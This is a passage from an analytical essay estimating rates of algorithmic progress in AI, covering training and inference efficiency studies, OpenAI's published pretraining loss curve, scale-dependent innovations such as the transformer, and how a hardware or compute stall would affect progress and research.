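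Removing both models lowers the weighted average from 57× to 44× and leaves the median at 16×, a smaller change than this objection implies. But the rates at individual levels range from about twofold to many thousandfold a year, which makes any precise overall figure doubtful. Most proprietary models are also missing, because their training compute is secret. Newer models may have had more tuning for the benchmarks, and the index measures reasoning models at their highest effort, when they use the most computation per answer. Ten- to twentyfold a year seems a fair estimate, though a true rate several times higher or lower would not be surprising.

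### The cost of running a model

Finished models also get cheaper to run. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, estimated how much of this is due to algorithms. They counted the tokens that each model used on a benchmark and multiplied them by the lowest price on archived lists from April 2024 to November 2025. For GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, this gave 138 prices for 93 models. They then fitted

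ln(price) = β0 + β1 logit(score) + β2 t

where t is the date. The logit stretches out scores near 0% and 100%, where a small gain means more. β2 gives the change in price at a constant score. Among models that offered the best value when they came out, the price of a given score fell 5× to 10× a year.

Prices can fall because chips improve or sellers cut their margins, so Gundlach and colleagues made two corrections. First, they looked only at open-weight models, which sellers can't mark up much because anyone can download and run them. Then they divided the fall in those models' prices by the fall in hardware prices, which left an improvement of about 3× a year from algorithms. The correction for margins is approximate, since open-weight models are usually months behind the best proprietary ones.

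The average also covers a wide range of rates. Before these corrections, the price of reaching a given level of GPQA-Diamond performance fell 31× a year at the highest level and 1.7× at the lowest. Meanwhile, the cost of running the best models of the time rose 3× to 18× a year, because developers kept making them larger and having them reason for longer.

### Similar numbers, different quantities

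| Estimate | What it measures | Fall per year | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Training compute for a given score, very small models, 2019–2025 | 1.9× | 44 months |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining compute for a given performance on text prediction, 2012–2023 | 2.8× | 27 months |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Training compute for a given capability, judged from the most capable models | 6× | 15 months |
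| Direct fit to record-setting models | Training compute to match a capability already reached, 2023–2025 | 16× to 57× | 7 to 10 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Computation to run a model at a given score, 2024–2025 | 3× | 25 months |

Two of these rates are close to threefold a year, but neither confirms the other, because they measure different things. One describes the training of models up to 2023, and the other describes the use of models since 2024. A developer can improve either one while making the other worse. Training a small model for much longer than usual makes it cheaper to run but uses more training compute to reach the same performance. Teaching a model to reason at length reduces the training compute needed but makes the model more expensive to run, as the two Qwen models showed. A forecaster who puts a threefold fall in running costs into a formula for training compute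 gets a plausible number only because the two rates happen to be similar.

The sixfold and sixteenfold rates can both be right. A year of better methods may give the best models a sixfold gain and let followers reach the previous year's level with one-sixteenth of the compute.

### OpenAI's loss data

All these estimates stop in 2025. In November 2026 OpenAI published a longer record, of a kind that companies normally keep private. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models going back to GPT-3.5. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes that developers use pretraining loss to compare their models and inform shared safety standards.

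The measure is log-perplexity, the average loss per token. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains that it is calculated by averaging the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next in a test text. OpenAI's test text comes from its own codebase and was not in the models' training data. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. These scores mean that GPT-4 typically gave the correct next token a 40% chance and the later model 47%.

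METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, noticed a sharp bend in the series. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits the series with two straight lines that meet in February 2026. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 per year before that date and by about 0.156 per year after it, which is 7.1 times as fast.

Progress before the bend was even slower than the first line suggests. The step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 was about 0.08, as much as the whole period's gain at 0.022 a year. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) points out that GPT-5.2 barely improved on GPT-4, which was almost three years older. GPT-4.5 did better, but it was a larger model. The sevenfold figure therefore compares 2026 with a period in which OpenAI's pretraining had improved very little.

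The measurements are also in doubt. OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artefact. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which can shift a per-token average, and it is unclear whether the series corrects for this. That change dates from 2024, so it can't explain a fall that began in 2026.

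If the fall is real, it could mean that OpenAI's researchers have suddenly become much better at finding improvements. The blog Don't Worry About the Vase cites the data as further evidence that AI progress is accelerating and will probably keep accelerating.

A more mundane explanation comes from gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud, which arrived around March 2026, as combining two years of accumulated research. By then OpenAI also had far more chips than its last successful scale-up had used, so once it had fixed its pretraining problems, it could do several larger training runs in quick succession. Spud and GPT-6.2 were five to six months apart, which is long enough for one of the largest runs, since outsiders usually estimate that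 these take three or four months. gw doesn't claim to have proved this, but treats it as the default explanation and criticises METR for leaving it out.

Epoch AI's account of GPT-5 fits this explanation. Epoch argues that OpenAI, under pressure from competitors, focused on the later stages of training in 2025, and that its next flagship model would probably use more training compute again.

The loss curve doesn't show which of these explanations is right, because OpenAI did not publish how much compute each model took. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. Suppose, for illustration, that log-perplexity falls by 0.1 for every tenfold increase in effective compute. A fall of 0.156 a year would then mean that effective compute was growing 36-fold a year. If OpenAI's training compute grew fivefold a year, in line with the long-run trend, better algorithms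 contributed the remaining factor of about 7. If OpenAI was catching up after a pause and its compute grew twelvefold, algorithms contributed only a factor of 3, the same as the old estimates.

Comparing GPT-4.5 with the later GPT-5.5 could help settle how fast algorithms are improving. The two models have similar log-perplexity, so the ratio of their training compute would directly measure how much OpenAI's pretraining methods improved between them.

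For now, gw's account seems the more likely of the two because it relies on events known before the data came out. Algorithmic progress still plays a part in this account, since two years of research went into Spud, but it is spread over a longer time. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to the model at 0.76, log-perplexity fell by about 0.04 a year, compared with 0.156.

### How much of recent progress is algorithmic

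Even a perfect record of pretraining loss would miss much of the improvement in AI models. OpenAI's models improved greatly between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 while their pretraining loss hardly moved. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, found a similar pattern in open-weight reasoning models. Among models with equal perplexity before the later training stages, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, rose 52% as fast as the best open-weight scores did (95% interval: 35% to 75%). About half of the progress in these models is therefore not reflected in pretraining loss. Ivanov is unsure whether this holds for the leading proprietary models.

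Twelve days after OpenAI's post, Anthropic released its own loss curve, which also falls over time. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. He knows how much compute Anthropic's models took to train, which outsiders have to guess. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, and he says that public estimates of their training compute have typically been too high.

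If outsiders overestimate the compute of the newest models by a larger factor than for older ones, they will underestimate algorithmic progress, because they attribute some gains from better methods to scale. An error of the same factor every year would not change the estimated rate.

Ho and colleagues found in 2024 that compute had mattered more than algorithms, but their data end in 2023 and cover only text prediction, so Kaplan's statement does not necessarily contradict their finding. The 2025 benchmark estimates fall between the two. With k at 0.168, fivefold yearly growth in training compute adds 0.168 × ln 5 = 0.27 units of capability a year, and better methods add about 0.30. The sum, 0.57, is close to the 0.55 that the best models gained, and slightly more than half of it comes from algorithms.

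### Which rate to use

The catch-up rate matters most for a regulator who sets a compute threshold, because it determines how soon other developers can reproduce a dangerous capability with less compute. It is also the relevant rate for anyone worried about hidden stocks of old chips. The inference rate affects how many copies of a finished model a given stock of chips can run.

The effect of a compute slowdown on the most capable models depends on the frontier rate. The benchmark estimates allow a rough calculation of this effect for the situations set out earlier, from a chip stall alone to no growth in training compute.

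| Situation | Growth of training compute per year | Capability gain per year | Change from current trends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current trends | 5× | 0.57 | |
| Chip stall | 3.5× | 0.51 | −11% |
| Chip stall, and runs at their maximum length | 2.5× | 0.45 | −20% |
| The same, and spending flat | none | 0.30 | −48% |

On these figures, a chip stall would hardly slow improvement in the best models, and even a complete freeze in training compute would only halve the rate. But Ho and colleagues put the yearly gain at fixed compute anywhere between 0.1 and 0.5 units, so a freeze could leave anything from a fifth of current progress to nearly all of it. The calculation also assumes that methods would keep improving at 0.30 units a year whatever happened to compute, and that figure is based entirely on models from years when developers' compute was growing.

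## Whether new algorithms need growing training runs to pay off

The estimate that a complete freeze in training compute would only halve the rate of improvement assumes that methods improve at the same pace whether or not training runs grow. If better methods save more in larger runs, some of the measured progress came from the extra compute and would end when runs stopped growing.

### Two curves with different slopes

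Researchers usually assume that a better method reduces the compute needed by the same factor at every scale, so if it halves the compute for a small run, it also halves it for a large one. On a chart of loss against compute with logarithmic scales, the new method's curve then runs parallel to the old one's. But some methods, called scale-dependent innovations, have a steeper curve, so the factor grows with the size of the run.

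The best-measured example is the transformer, the network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017 and that nearly all language models now use. It replaced the LSTM (long short-term memory network), which reads text one token at a time. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by an MIT group that includes Gundlach and Lynch, fits a power law to each design. If C is training compute in FLOP, the loss above a floor of 1.9, which no model can get below, is

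LSTM: 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

transformer: 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

Setting the two losses equal gives the compute a transformer needs to match an LSTM trained with C. Dividing C by that amount gives the efficiency gain:

gain = (39.7/86.2)^(1/0.093) × C^(1 − 0.067/0.093) ≈ 0.00024 × C^0.28

The same invention gives a gain of about 7× for an LSTM run of 10^16 FLOP and about 340× for one of 10^22 FLOP. The larger figure is an extrapolation, since the group's LSTM runs were far smaller.

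### Accounting for a decade of progress

The MIT researchers wanted to explain a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues, which implies that pretraining became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They began with ablations on a tiny modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters. In each ablation, they swapped one part of the model for an older version and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss.

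| Newer component | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|
| Rescaling signals before each layer instead of after it | 1.87× |
| A better rule for adjusting parameters (AdamW instead of SGD) | 1.67× |
| A better way of encoding word order (rotary encoding) | 1.44× |
| A better function inside each layer (SwiGLU) | 1.17× |
| A newer schedule for the size of adjustments | under 1.05× |

These gains are small, and together they add up to less than their product. When the researchers reverted four components introduced after 2017 together, efficiency fell by a factor of only 1.33, although multiplying the separate results gives 3.55. Moving from an LSTM to a modern transformer improved efficiency 7.9× at this size, against a predicted 21.7×. The researchers explain the gap by saying that parts of a model are adapted to one another, so an old part fits badly into a new design and makes its replacement look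 more important than it was.

Some innovations were too hard to test at this size, including mixture of experts, which divides parts of a network into many sub-networks and uses only a few for each token. Even using other studies' estimates for these innovations, the researchers could explain less than a 100-fold gain in small runs.

To see how the gains change with scale, they then trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million on the same web text. The LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformers to reach an easy loss target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The refinements since 2017 hardly changed the scaling exponent, which was 0.089 for a transformer without them and 0.093 for the modern version. The choice between AdamW and SGD hardly changed it either.

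The MIT group identified one other change whose benefit depends on scale, in how developers divide compute between parameters and data. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and his colleagues recommended putting most of any increase into larger models, with parameters growing as C^0.73 and data as C^0.27, where C is compute. Two years later DeepMind researchers found that the two should grow equally, a rule known as Chinchilla scaling after the model they trained. Under the MIT group's formula, the gain from switching to the newer rule is about 1.2× at 10^20 FLOP and 7× at 10^23. The group calculated these gains from DeepMind's scaling law, and nobody knows how many developers followed the older advice.

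Altogether the researchers could reconstruct a gain of 3,360× at the compute levels of 2023. The transformer accounts for 352× of it, Chinchilla scaling for 3.7×, and everything else for about 2.6×. On a logarithmic scale, the transformer and Chinchilla scaling together make up

(ln 352 + ln 3.7) / ln 3,360 ≈ 88%

The transformer contributes 72 percentage points of this and Chinchilla scaling 16. The paper's first version, from November 2025, reconstructed a gain of 6,930× by 2023, with a scale-dependent share of 89%, and a gain of 21,400× up to 2025, with a share of 91%. The revision halved the total for 2023 but barely changed the share. Neither version accounts for the whole 22,000-fold gain. On the current figures, the two scale-dependent changes account for a little over 70% of it, again on a logarithmic scale.

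The total is very uncertain. If the gap between the two exponents is up to a quarter smaller or larger than measured, with the loss at 10^16 FLOP unchanged, the total could be anywhere from 485× to 35,860×. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho, the lead author of the 22,000-fold estimate, accepts that scale-dependence matters but criticises the researchers for extrapolating across about five orders of magnitude. The researchers also acknowledge that better tuning might improve the LSTMs, which few people have tried to scale, whereas transformers have had years of such work. The scale-dependent share is more robust than the total, because the transformer and Chinchilla scaling supplied most of the gain in every variation the researchers tried.

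### Why the starting point changes the rate

A developer could train the same design every year, a modern transformer with a mixture of experts, and change only the size of the run. The MIT researchers calculate that, if runs grow at the historical rate, the model's efficiency relative to an LSTM rises by about 63% a year, even though the design hasn't changed. They assume that its efficiency relative to an ordinary transformer stays at 2×, so that measure doesn't grow.

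A long-run estimate that starts from LSTMs can therefore show steady progress in years when nobody finds a better method. A forecaster who applied that rate to a hardware stall in which compute stayed constant would be counting gains that require growing training runs.

*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives a rough size for the error using the first version's figures for 2017 to 2025. With training runs growing as they actually did, the gain was 21,400×, or about 3.5× a year. With compute held at 10^18 FLOP, it was only 155×, or about 1.9× a year. Most of that smaller gain comes from the transformer, which was worth about 91× at 2017 compute levels. Without it, developers would have gained less than 2× in eight years.

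By this calculation, progress during a stall would depend heavily on whether researchers found another method as good as the transformer. But the calculation leaves out better training data and the later stages of training. Patel and Han kept all their runs small and still measured a gain of 1.9× a year, most of it from data. (This matches the 1.9× above only by coincidence, since the two calculations cover different innovations.) Epoch AI also points out that models improved over the year before its post without much growth in training compute. It thinks better data explains this more easily than scale-dependent methods do.

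The split between fixed and growing gains may also need adjusting. The MIT group counted mixture of experts as a constant 2× gain, but Forethought cites two studies that found larger gains, 7× at 10^22 FLOP in one and 20× at 10^20 FLOP in the other, and in both the gain grew with the size of the run. Their estimates differ, but both studies suggest that the MIT group understated how much gains depend on scale. The gain from data filtering may instead shrink as runs grow. One study found that filtering helps small runs but that, with enough compute, developers do best without it.

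### What tests on small models can show

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) sorts innovations into two groups. Compute-independent innovations bring similar gains at low and high compute, while compute-dependent ones help a great deal in large runs but bring little or no gain at low compute, and may even do harm there. The paper's compute-independent group includes layer normalisation (rescaling the signals within a network), rotary encoding and FlashAttention (a faster way of running part of the transformer).

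The compute-dependent group includes the transformer, the mixture of experts and several methods for saving work or memory. The estimate for the transformer comes from the paper that introduced it. The best earlier model for translating English into French took 7.7 × 10^19 FLOP to train, while a basic transformer did about as well or better with 3.3 × 10^18, a gain in training efficiency of more than 20×. A larger transformer showed a gain of more than 50× over another competing model.

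They then tested several of the methods on nanoGPT, a small open-source language model, at two sizes. Josephson, one of the co-authors, describes the test model as having about 165 million parameters (*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, 2025). The three compute-independent methods together cut the compute needed to reach a given loss by up to 3.5×. The compute-dependent methods made the smaller models worse and made little difference as size increased.

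The experiment shows that some improvements don't need large runs, so a stall would not stop all progress. However, part of the 3.5× gain may not count towards a legal threshold. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* notes that FlashAttention saves time and energy but doesn't change the number of operations.

The results for compute-dependent methods are harder to interpret. If a method hurts performance at one model size and neither helps nor hurts at a larger one, it may go on to give a tenfold gain or it may never be worth using, and researchers can't tell which from models this small. Sanderson and colleagues therefore relied mostly on published results and on which methods appear only in the largest models. They also couldn't feasibly test a full mixture of experts, one of the innovations that matter most to their argument.

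### DeepSeek-V3

The best-known case of efficiency under a chip shortage is DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. Its training took 2.788 million hours of chip time on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market with slower connections between chips. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which performed about as well or somewhat worse, took 30.84 million hours on H100s, about eleven times as much.

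Sanderson and colleagues attribute the difference partly to three methods. A mixture of experts used only a fraction of the model's 671 billion parameters for each token. Latent attention compressed what the model kept in memory about earlier text. Mixed-precision training did much of the arithmetic with numbers stored in fewer bits.

The elevenfold gap between DeepSeek's model and Llama 3.1 405B overstates what these methods achieved. Using lower-precision numbers saved time but didn't reduce the FLOP needed, and Llama 3.1 405B is an inefficient model to compare against. Some people also doubt that DeepSeek's figures are accurate, and the figures cover only the training of the finished model, not the research behind it.

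Sanderson and colleagues see DeepSeek-V3 as evidence that capabilities could keep improving if growth in compute suddenly stopped. DeepSeek couldn't buy the chips it wanted, and its chief executive has said that the company's problem was export bans, not money. On this reading, the shortage led DeepSeek to find ways to use compute more efficiently.

Josephson accepts this but stresses that the methods DeepSeek benefited from most "work best at scale". Mixtures of experts bring their largest gains in runs above roughly 10^23 FLOP, and they need a cluster with enough memory for all the experts and fast connections between them. A developer with a few dozen chips could not have achieved the same savings. He concludes that controls on hardware slow progress by making such breakthroughs harder to find and test, but probably don't stop it.

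The two readings are compatible, because a method can need a large run without needing ever larger ones. DeepSeek's run was large but far from a record, and the company still made it much more efficient. If hardware progress stalled, developers would still have clusters at least as large as today's, so they could keep using methods that only work at that scale. They would lose the extra gains those methods would have brought in larger runs.

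### Davidson's correction

How much that additional gain matters depends on how long a period the estimate covers. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, asks whether AI systems that automated AI research could improve very rapidly without more hardware. That scenario also holds compute roughly constant, so the same correction for scale-dependence applies to a stall. He concludes that scale-dependence slows progress at constant compute, but probably not by much.

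He argues that AI companies can compare each new model with their own methods from a few months or a year earlier. Training runs don't grow much in that time, so their growth can't inflate the gain much. An estimate that compares today's models with the LSTMs of 2012 includes the effects of a decade of growth.

He illustrates this with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and another, using better methods, with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. Its scaling curve for the 2025 methods shows that they would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the newer model. The apparent efficiency gain is

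10^26 / (3 × 10^25) ≈ 3.3×

To remove the effect of growth, the company trains a smaller model with the 2026 methods and only 10^25 FLOP. Matching that model with the 2025 methods would take 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, so the gain at constant compute is

(2.5 × 10^25) / 10^25 = 2.5×

In this example, growth inflated the gain by a factor of 1.33. Without growth, the company would still become 2.5 times as efficient in a year. Davidson suspects that rumours of tenfold yearly gains come from the simpler calculation. He asks companies to publish the corrected figure, which they could measure by training a scaled-down model with their new methods.

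Because the numbers are invented, they illustrate the method but don't show that the correction is small. The measured curves for LSTMs and transformers provide a harsher test. In terms of the transformer's own training compute T, its advantage grows as

T^(0.093/0.067 − 1) ≈ T^0.39

A run three times as large therefore multiplies the advantage by 3^0.39, or about 1.5×. If all the company's new methods in 2026 were as scale-dependent as the transformer, its gain would fall from 3.3× to about 2.2×. The correction would be larger than in Davidson's example, but the company would still more than double its efficiency in a year.

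### What a stall would remove

The same exponent gives a rough idea of how much a stall would reduce the sixfold yearly rate that Ho and colleagues estimated for the best models in 2025. When training compute grows fivefold a year, that growth alone multiplies the yearly gain from methods as scale-dependent as the transformer by 5^0.39, or about 1.9. Without it, the sixfold rate would fall to about 3.2×, assuming researchers keep finding methods at the same rate.

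| Situation | Growth of training compute per year | Algorithmic progress per year |
|---|---|---|
| Current trends | 5× | 6× |
| Chip stall | 3.5× | 5.2× |
| Chip stall, and runs at their maximum length | 2.5× | 4.6× |
| The same, and spending flat | none | 3.2× |

A chip stall alone would still make little difference. If training runs stopped growing entirely, the best models would gain about 0.20 units of capability a year on Ho and colleagues' scale (0.168 × ln 3.2), about a third of the current pace. The estimate without scale-dependence was 0.30. The assumption about the slope is pessimistic for most of the refinements in the MIT tests, which hardly changed the slope, but optimistic for anything like Chinchilla scaling, whose advantage grows faster than the transformer's in very large runs.

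A cap on the size of training runs is also more effective if algorithmic progress depends on scale. Forethought discusses a proposed international agreement that would cap runs at 10^24 FLOP and ban some algorithmic research, partly because its designers expect the compute needed for a given capability to fall threefold a year. If much of that fall requires larger runs, the cap would slow it and weaken the case for banning research. But improvements that don't need larger runs would still accumulate under the cap, which is why Josephson expects thresholds to become harder to set.

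A stall might also affect which methods researchers find. Forethought argues that growing runs make scale-dependent methods easier to notice. At today's scale, for example, even a badly built transformer would obviously beat an LSTM. If runs stopped growing, researchers would lose that help. But developers have only recently reached runs of 10^26 FLOP, and there may be good methods for that scale that nobody has found yet. Past progress in smaller runs gives little indication of how many there are.

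## Whether algorithm research can continue on a fixed stock of chips

The estimate that algorithms would still improve about 3.2-fold a year if training runs stopped growing assumes researchers keep finding new methods at the same rate. But researchers need chips too, because they usually have to train models with a new idea and compare the results to find out whether it works. Experiment compute is the compute a developer spends on these trials, rather than on final training runs or serving users.

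Experiment compute, like training compute, would stop growing only if chips stopped improving and spending stopped rising. That is the case to test, because the argument depends on algorithms improving while compute stays fixed.

### Substitutes and complements

How much a fixed stock of chips would slow research depends on whether extra researchers can make up for missing chips. Economists call two inputs substitutes if more of one can largely replace the other, and complements if each is of little use without the other. Kwa, a researcher at METR, gives butter and margarine as an example of substitutes, and left and right shoes as an example of complements (Kwa 2026).

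A simple production function covers both cases:

research effort = (½ K^ρ + ½ L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

K is experiment compute, L is researchers' labour, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily compute and labour can replace each other. The two inputs are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. When σ is 1, the formula becomes √(K × L), and when σ is 0, effort equals the scarcer input. The equal weights are only for illustration.

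Suppose the stock of chips is fixed and labour grows tenfold, through hiring or because AI systems do some of the work.

| Elasticity σ | Research effort with ten times the labour | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1× | 1× |
| 0.5 | 1.8× | 2× |
| 1 | 3.2× | no limit |
| 2.58 | 4.6× | no limit |

If σ, the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute, is well below 1, adding labour soon stops helping. If σ is 1 or more, a developer can keep increasing its research effort by adding labour, without buying more chips.

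### Two estimates from the same data

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Computation became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages between 2014 and 2024. If companies respond to such a change by using far more compute per employee, the two inputs are probably substitutes. Assuming that each company chooses the cheapest mix for the research it wants to do,

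ln(K/H) = σ ln(w/r) + constant

where H is the number of employees, w their wage and r the price of compute. Fitting this to 27 yearly observations gave a σ of 2.58, which makes compute and researchers strong substitutes.

They then replaced research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, which is its research compute divided by its training compute. They did this because researchers may learn a lot about a model trained with 10^22 FLOP from an experiment that uses 10^20 FLOP, but much less about a model trained with 10^26. The cost of each near-frontier experiment had risen faster than wages. With this measure, the estimate of σ fell to −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that experiments and researchers are perfect complements.

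Neither estimate is secure. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption keeps the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they warn that the estimate of −0.10 could be badly wrong as a result. The estimate of 2.58 dropped to 0.89 when they calculated compute prices another way, putting it just below 1, the threshold between complements and substitutes. They describe their robustness checks as qualitatively similar to the main results, but whether σ is above or below 1 matters a great deal, even when it is close to 1.

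*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes the evidence on compute bottlenecks as mixed and says it is unclear whether experiments need proportionally more compute as frontier training runs grow. This uncertainty would matter less in a freeze than it does today. If research compute and training compute both stop growing, the ratio between them stays the same, so a company can run as many near-frontier experiments as before. Extra researchers would add nothing if σ were zero, but existing research would not run short of experiments, as it might if models kept getting bigger.

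### Whether effort would move to algorithms

The argument also depends on developers responding to a stall by putting more effort into software. Whitfill and Wu's equation gives a rough idea of how much. The amount of computation a dollar buys has grown about 1.4× a year. If that growth stopped while wages kept to their trend, then with σ at 2.58, companies' research compute per employee after one year would be lower than otherwise by a factor of 1.4^2.58, or about 2.4. They would rely more on people and less on chips. With σ at zero, the stall would not change the mix.

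There may be little idle research talent for a hardware stall to redirect, because developers already have strong reasons to look for better algorithms. Doubling the efficiency of a training run is worth as much to them as doubling the number of chips, and it costs far less once they know how to do it. Hiring has limits too, because good researchers are scarce and ten people do not get ten times as much done as one.

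A stall would probably change what researchers work on and how they test it. With no new chips coming, they would have reason to run smaller trials, stop unpromising ones earlier and favour ideas that need little compute to test.

### What past innovations cost

The compute used for past discoveries gives some idea of how far researchers could get with tests that need little compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3. For each one, Barnett added up the compute used to train all the models for the paper that introduced it, and recorded the total speed of the researchers' hardware.

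Many of the innovations took little compute to develop. The experiments in the original transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight chips that together were less than a tenth as fast as one H100. An A100 could repeat them all in about a day and a half at full speed. Nine of the 36 innovations needed a negligible number of operations, because they were more efficient ways of doing the same calculation, which researchers could check without training a full model. Some of these still needed a lot of hardware. ZeRO, a method for spreading training across many chips, took hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s.

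Barnett then asked which innovations researchers could still have developed under a compute cap. Limiting them to the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would have ruled out about half, as would limiting them to eight H100s. He concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that the chips already in China and other rival states are probably enough for current research.

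But half of the innovations did not necessarily produce half of the gains, and Barnett leaves the value of each innovation to future work. The half that needed less compute may have included most of the value, since the transformer, the largest contributor in the MIT group's accounting, would have fit easily under either cap. Chinchilla scaling came from comparing many training runs of different sizes, so a cap would have made it harder to find. This comparison depends heavily on one invention from 2017, and it leaves out the later stages of training.

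The compute estimates are also incomplete, because Barnett counted only published experiments and left out failed attempts, the earlier work that researchers built on, and later tests that showed a method still worked at scale. The transformer took little compute to invent, but people needed much larger runs to learn how valuable it was. The estimates could also be too high in some cases, because researchers who had plenty of compute may have used more than they needed.

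The trend is less encouraging for research on a fixed stock of chips. The number of operations used to develop an innovation grew 2.5× a year (95% interval: 1.9× to 3.4×) among innovations that took a significant number. The speed of the hardware used grew 2.1× a year across all the innovations. If both trends continue to 2028, a typical innovation will take 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s, which is more than the roughly 750 H100s at which the new US rule on remote access starts to require a licence.

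Large developers have far more chips than this, so a freeze would not stop them from running any one such project, though they could run fewer of them. If the compute for each innovation kept growing 2.5× a year, a fixed stock would support only a sixteenth as many after three years. That growth would continue if easy ideas are running out, but it would stop when the chip supply stopped growing if researchers ran bigger experiments simply because they had more chips. Barnett found that innovations on larger hardware used more operations, which fits the second explanation but doesn't rule out the first.

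### A model in which compute drives algorithms

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) adopts the pessimistic view of a freeze and works out what follows from it. The paper measures capability by METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs to do the software tasks that an AI system completes 50% of the time. The time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

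Their model has two equations:

time horizon = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

C is training compute and A is algorithmic efficiency, so A × C is effective compute. E is experiment compute. The second equation gives how fast algorithms improve. A positive β means that each further percentage gain takes more work, because researchers find the easier ideas first. λ determines how much faster researchers make progress when they have more compute. Labour is not in the equation because Whitfill and colleagues assume that chips, not people, limit research. They acknowledge that this assumption rules out rapid improvement through software alone.

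If experiment compute grows at a constant rate for long enough, algorithmic progress settles at a constant rate too:

growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

Growing compute makes up for ideas getting harder to find. Whitfill and colleagues also assume that training and experiments keep constant shares of total research and development (R&D) compute, and that the time horizon is a power function of effective compute. Then

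growth of time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

where γ measures how strongly the horizon responds to effective compute. Everything in front of the growth of compute is constant, so if compute grows half as fast, so does the time horizon.

Suppose compute has been growing 5× a year and algorithmic efficiency 3.5× a year. The second figure is roughly what Whitfill and colleagues estimate. Halving a growth rate means taking the square root of the yearly factor.

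| | Before | Compute growth halved |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | 5× a year | 2.2× a year |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 3.5× a year | 1.9× a year |
| Effective compute | 17.5× a year | 4.2× a year |
| Doubling time of the time horizon | 7 months | 14 months |

Going from tasks of one hour to tasks of one working month, or about 167 hours, takes 7.4 doublings. That would take a little over four years at the pace before the slowdown and more than eight and a half years at the pace after it.

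If compute stops growing completely, the long-run formula gives no algorithmic progress at all, but progress would take time to fade. The second equation implies that after t years with constant E,

growth of A = (old growth of A) / (1 + λ × old growth of E × t)

With λ at 1 and the same starting rates, algorithmic progress falls from 3.5× a year to 1.6× after one year and 1.2× after three. Efficiency improves about fourfold over the three years, compared with 43-fold on the old trend. With λ at 0.5, it improves nearly sevenfold. Researchers would still find better methods, but much more slowly than the 3.2× a year expected from scale-dependence alone.

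Whitfill and colleagues also apply the model to OpenAI's forecasts of its compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. The model then predicts that AI systems will reach 50% reliability on month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. It predicts 80% reliability seven years later than a simple extrapolation suggests. This delay is longer because the higher standard takes longer to reach, so more of the progress toward it happens after the slowdown.

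They tested part of the model on different sizes of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The time horizon rose roughly as a power of training compute, with similar slopes for both families. A single slope explained about 91% of the variation that remained after allowing for differences between models and benchmarks. This supports the first equation, though the curve flattened somewhat for the largest models. The experiment didn't test whether compute drives algorithmic progress, because the methods within each family never changed.

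The whole forecast therefore depends on an assumption that the data can't confirm. From 2019 to 2025, compute, staff and capability all grew together, so the same record would fit a model in which researchers' labour mattered just as much. Whitfill and colleagues consider such a version in an appendix:

growth of A = (λ/β) × [(1 − α) × growth of E + α × growth of L]

Here α is the weight on labour. If α is 0.55 and labour grows as fast as compute used to, freezing compute slows algorithmic progress from 3.5× a year to a steady rate of about 2×. No company can hire five times as many good researchers every year, so only AI systems could supply labour at that rate.

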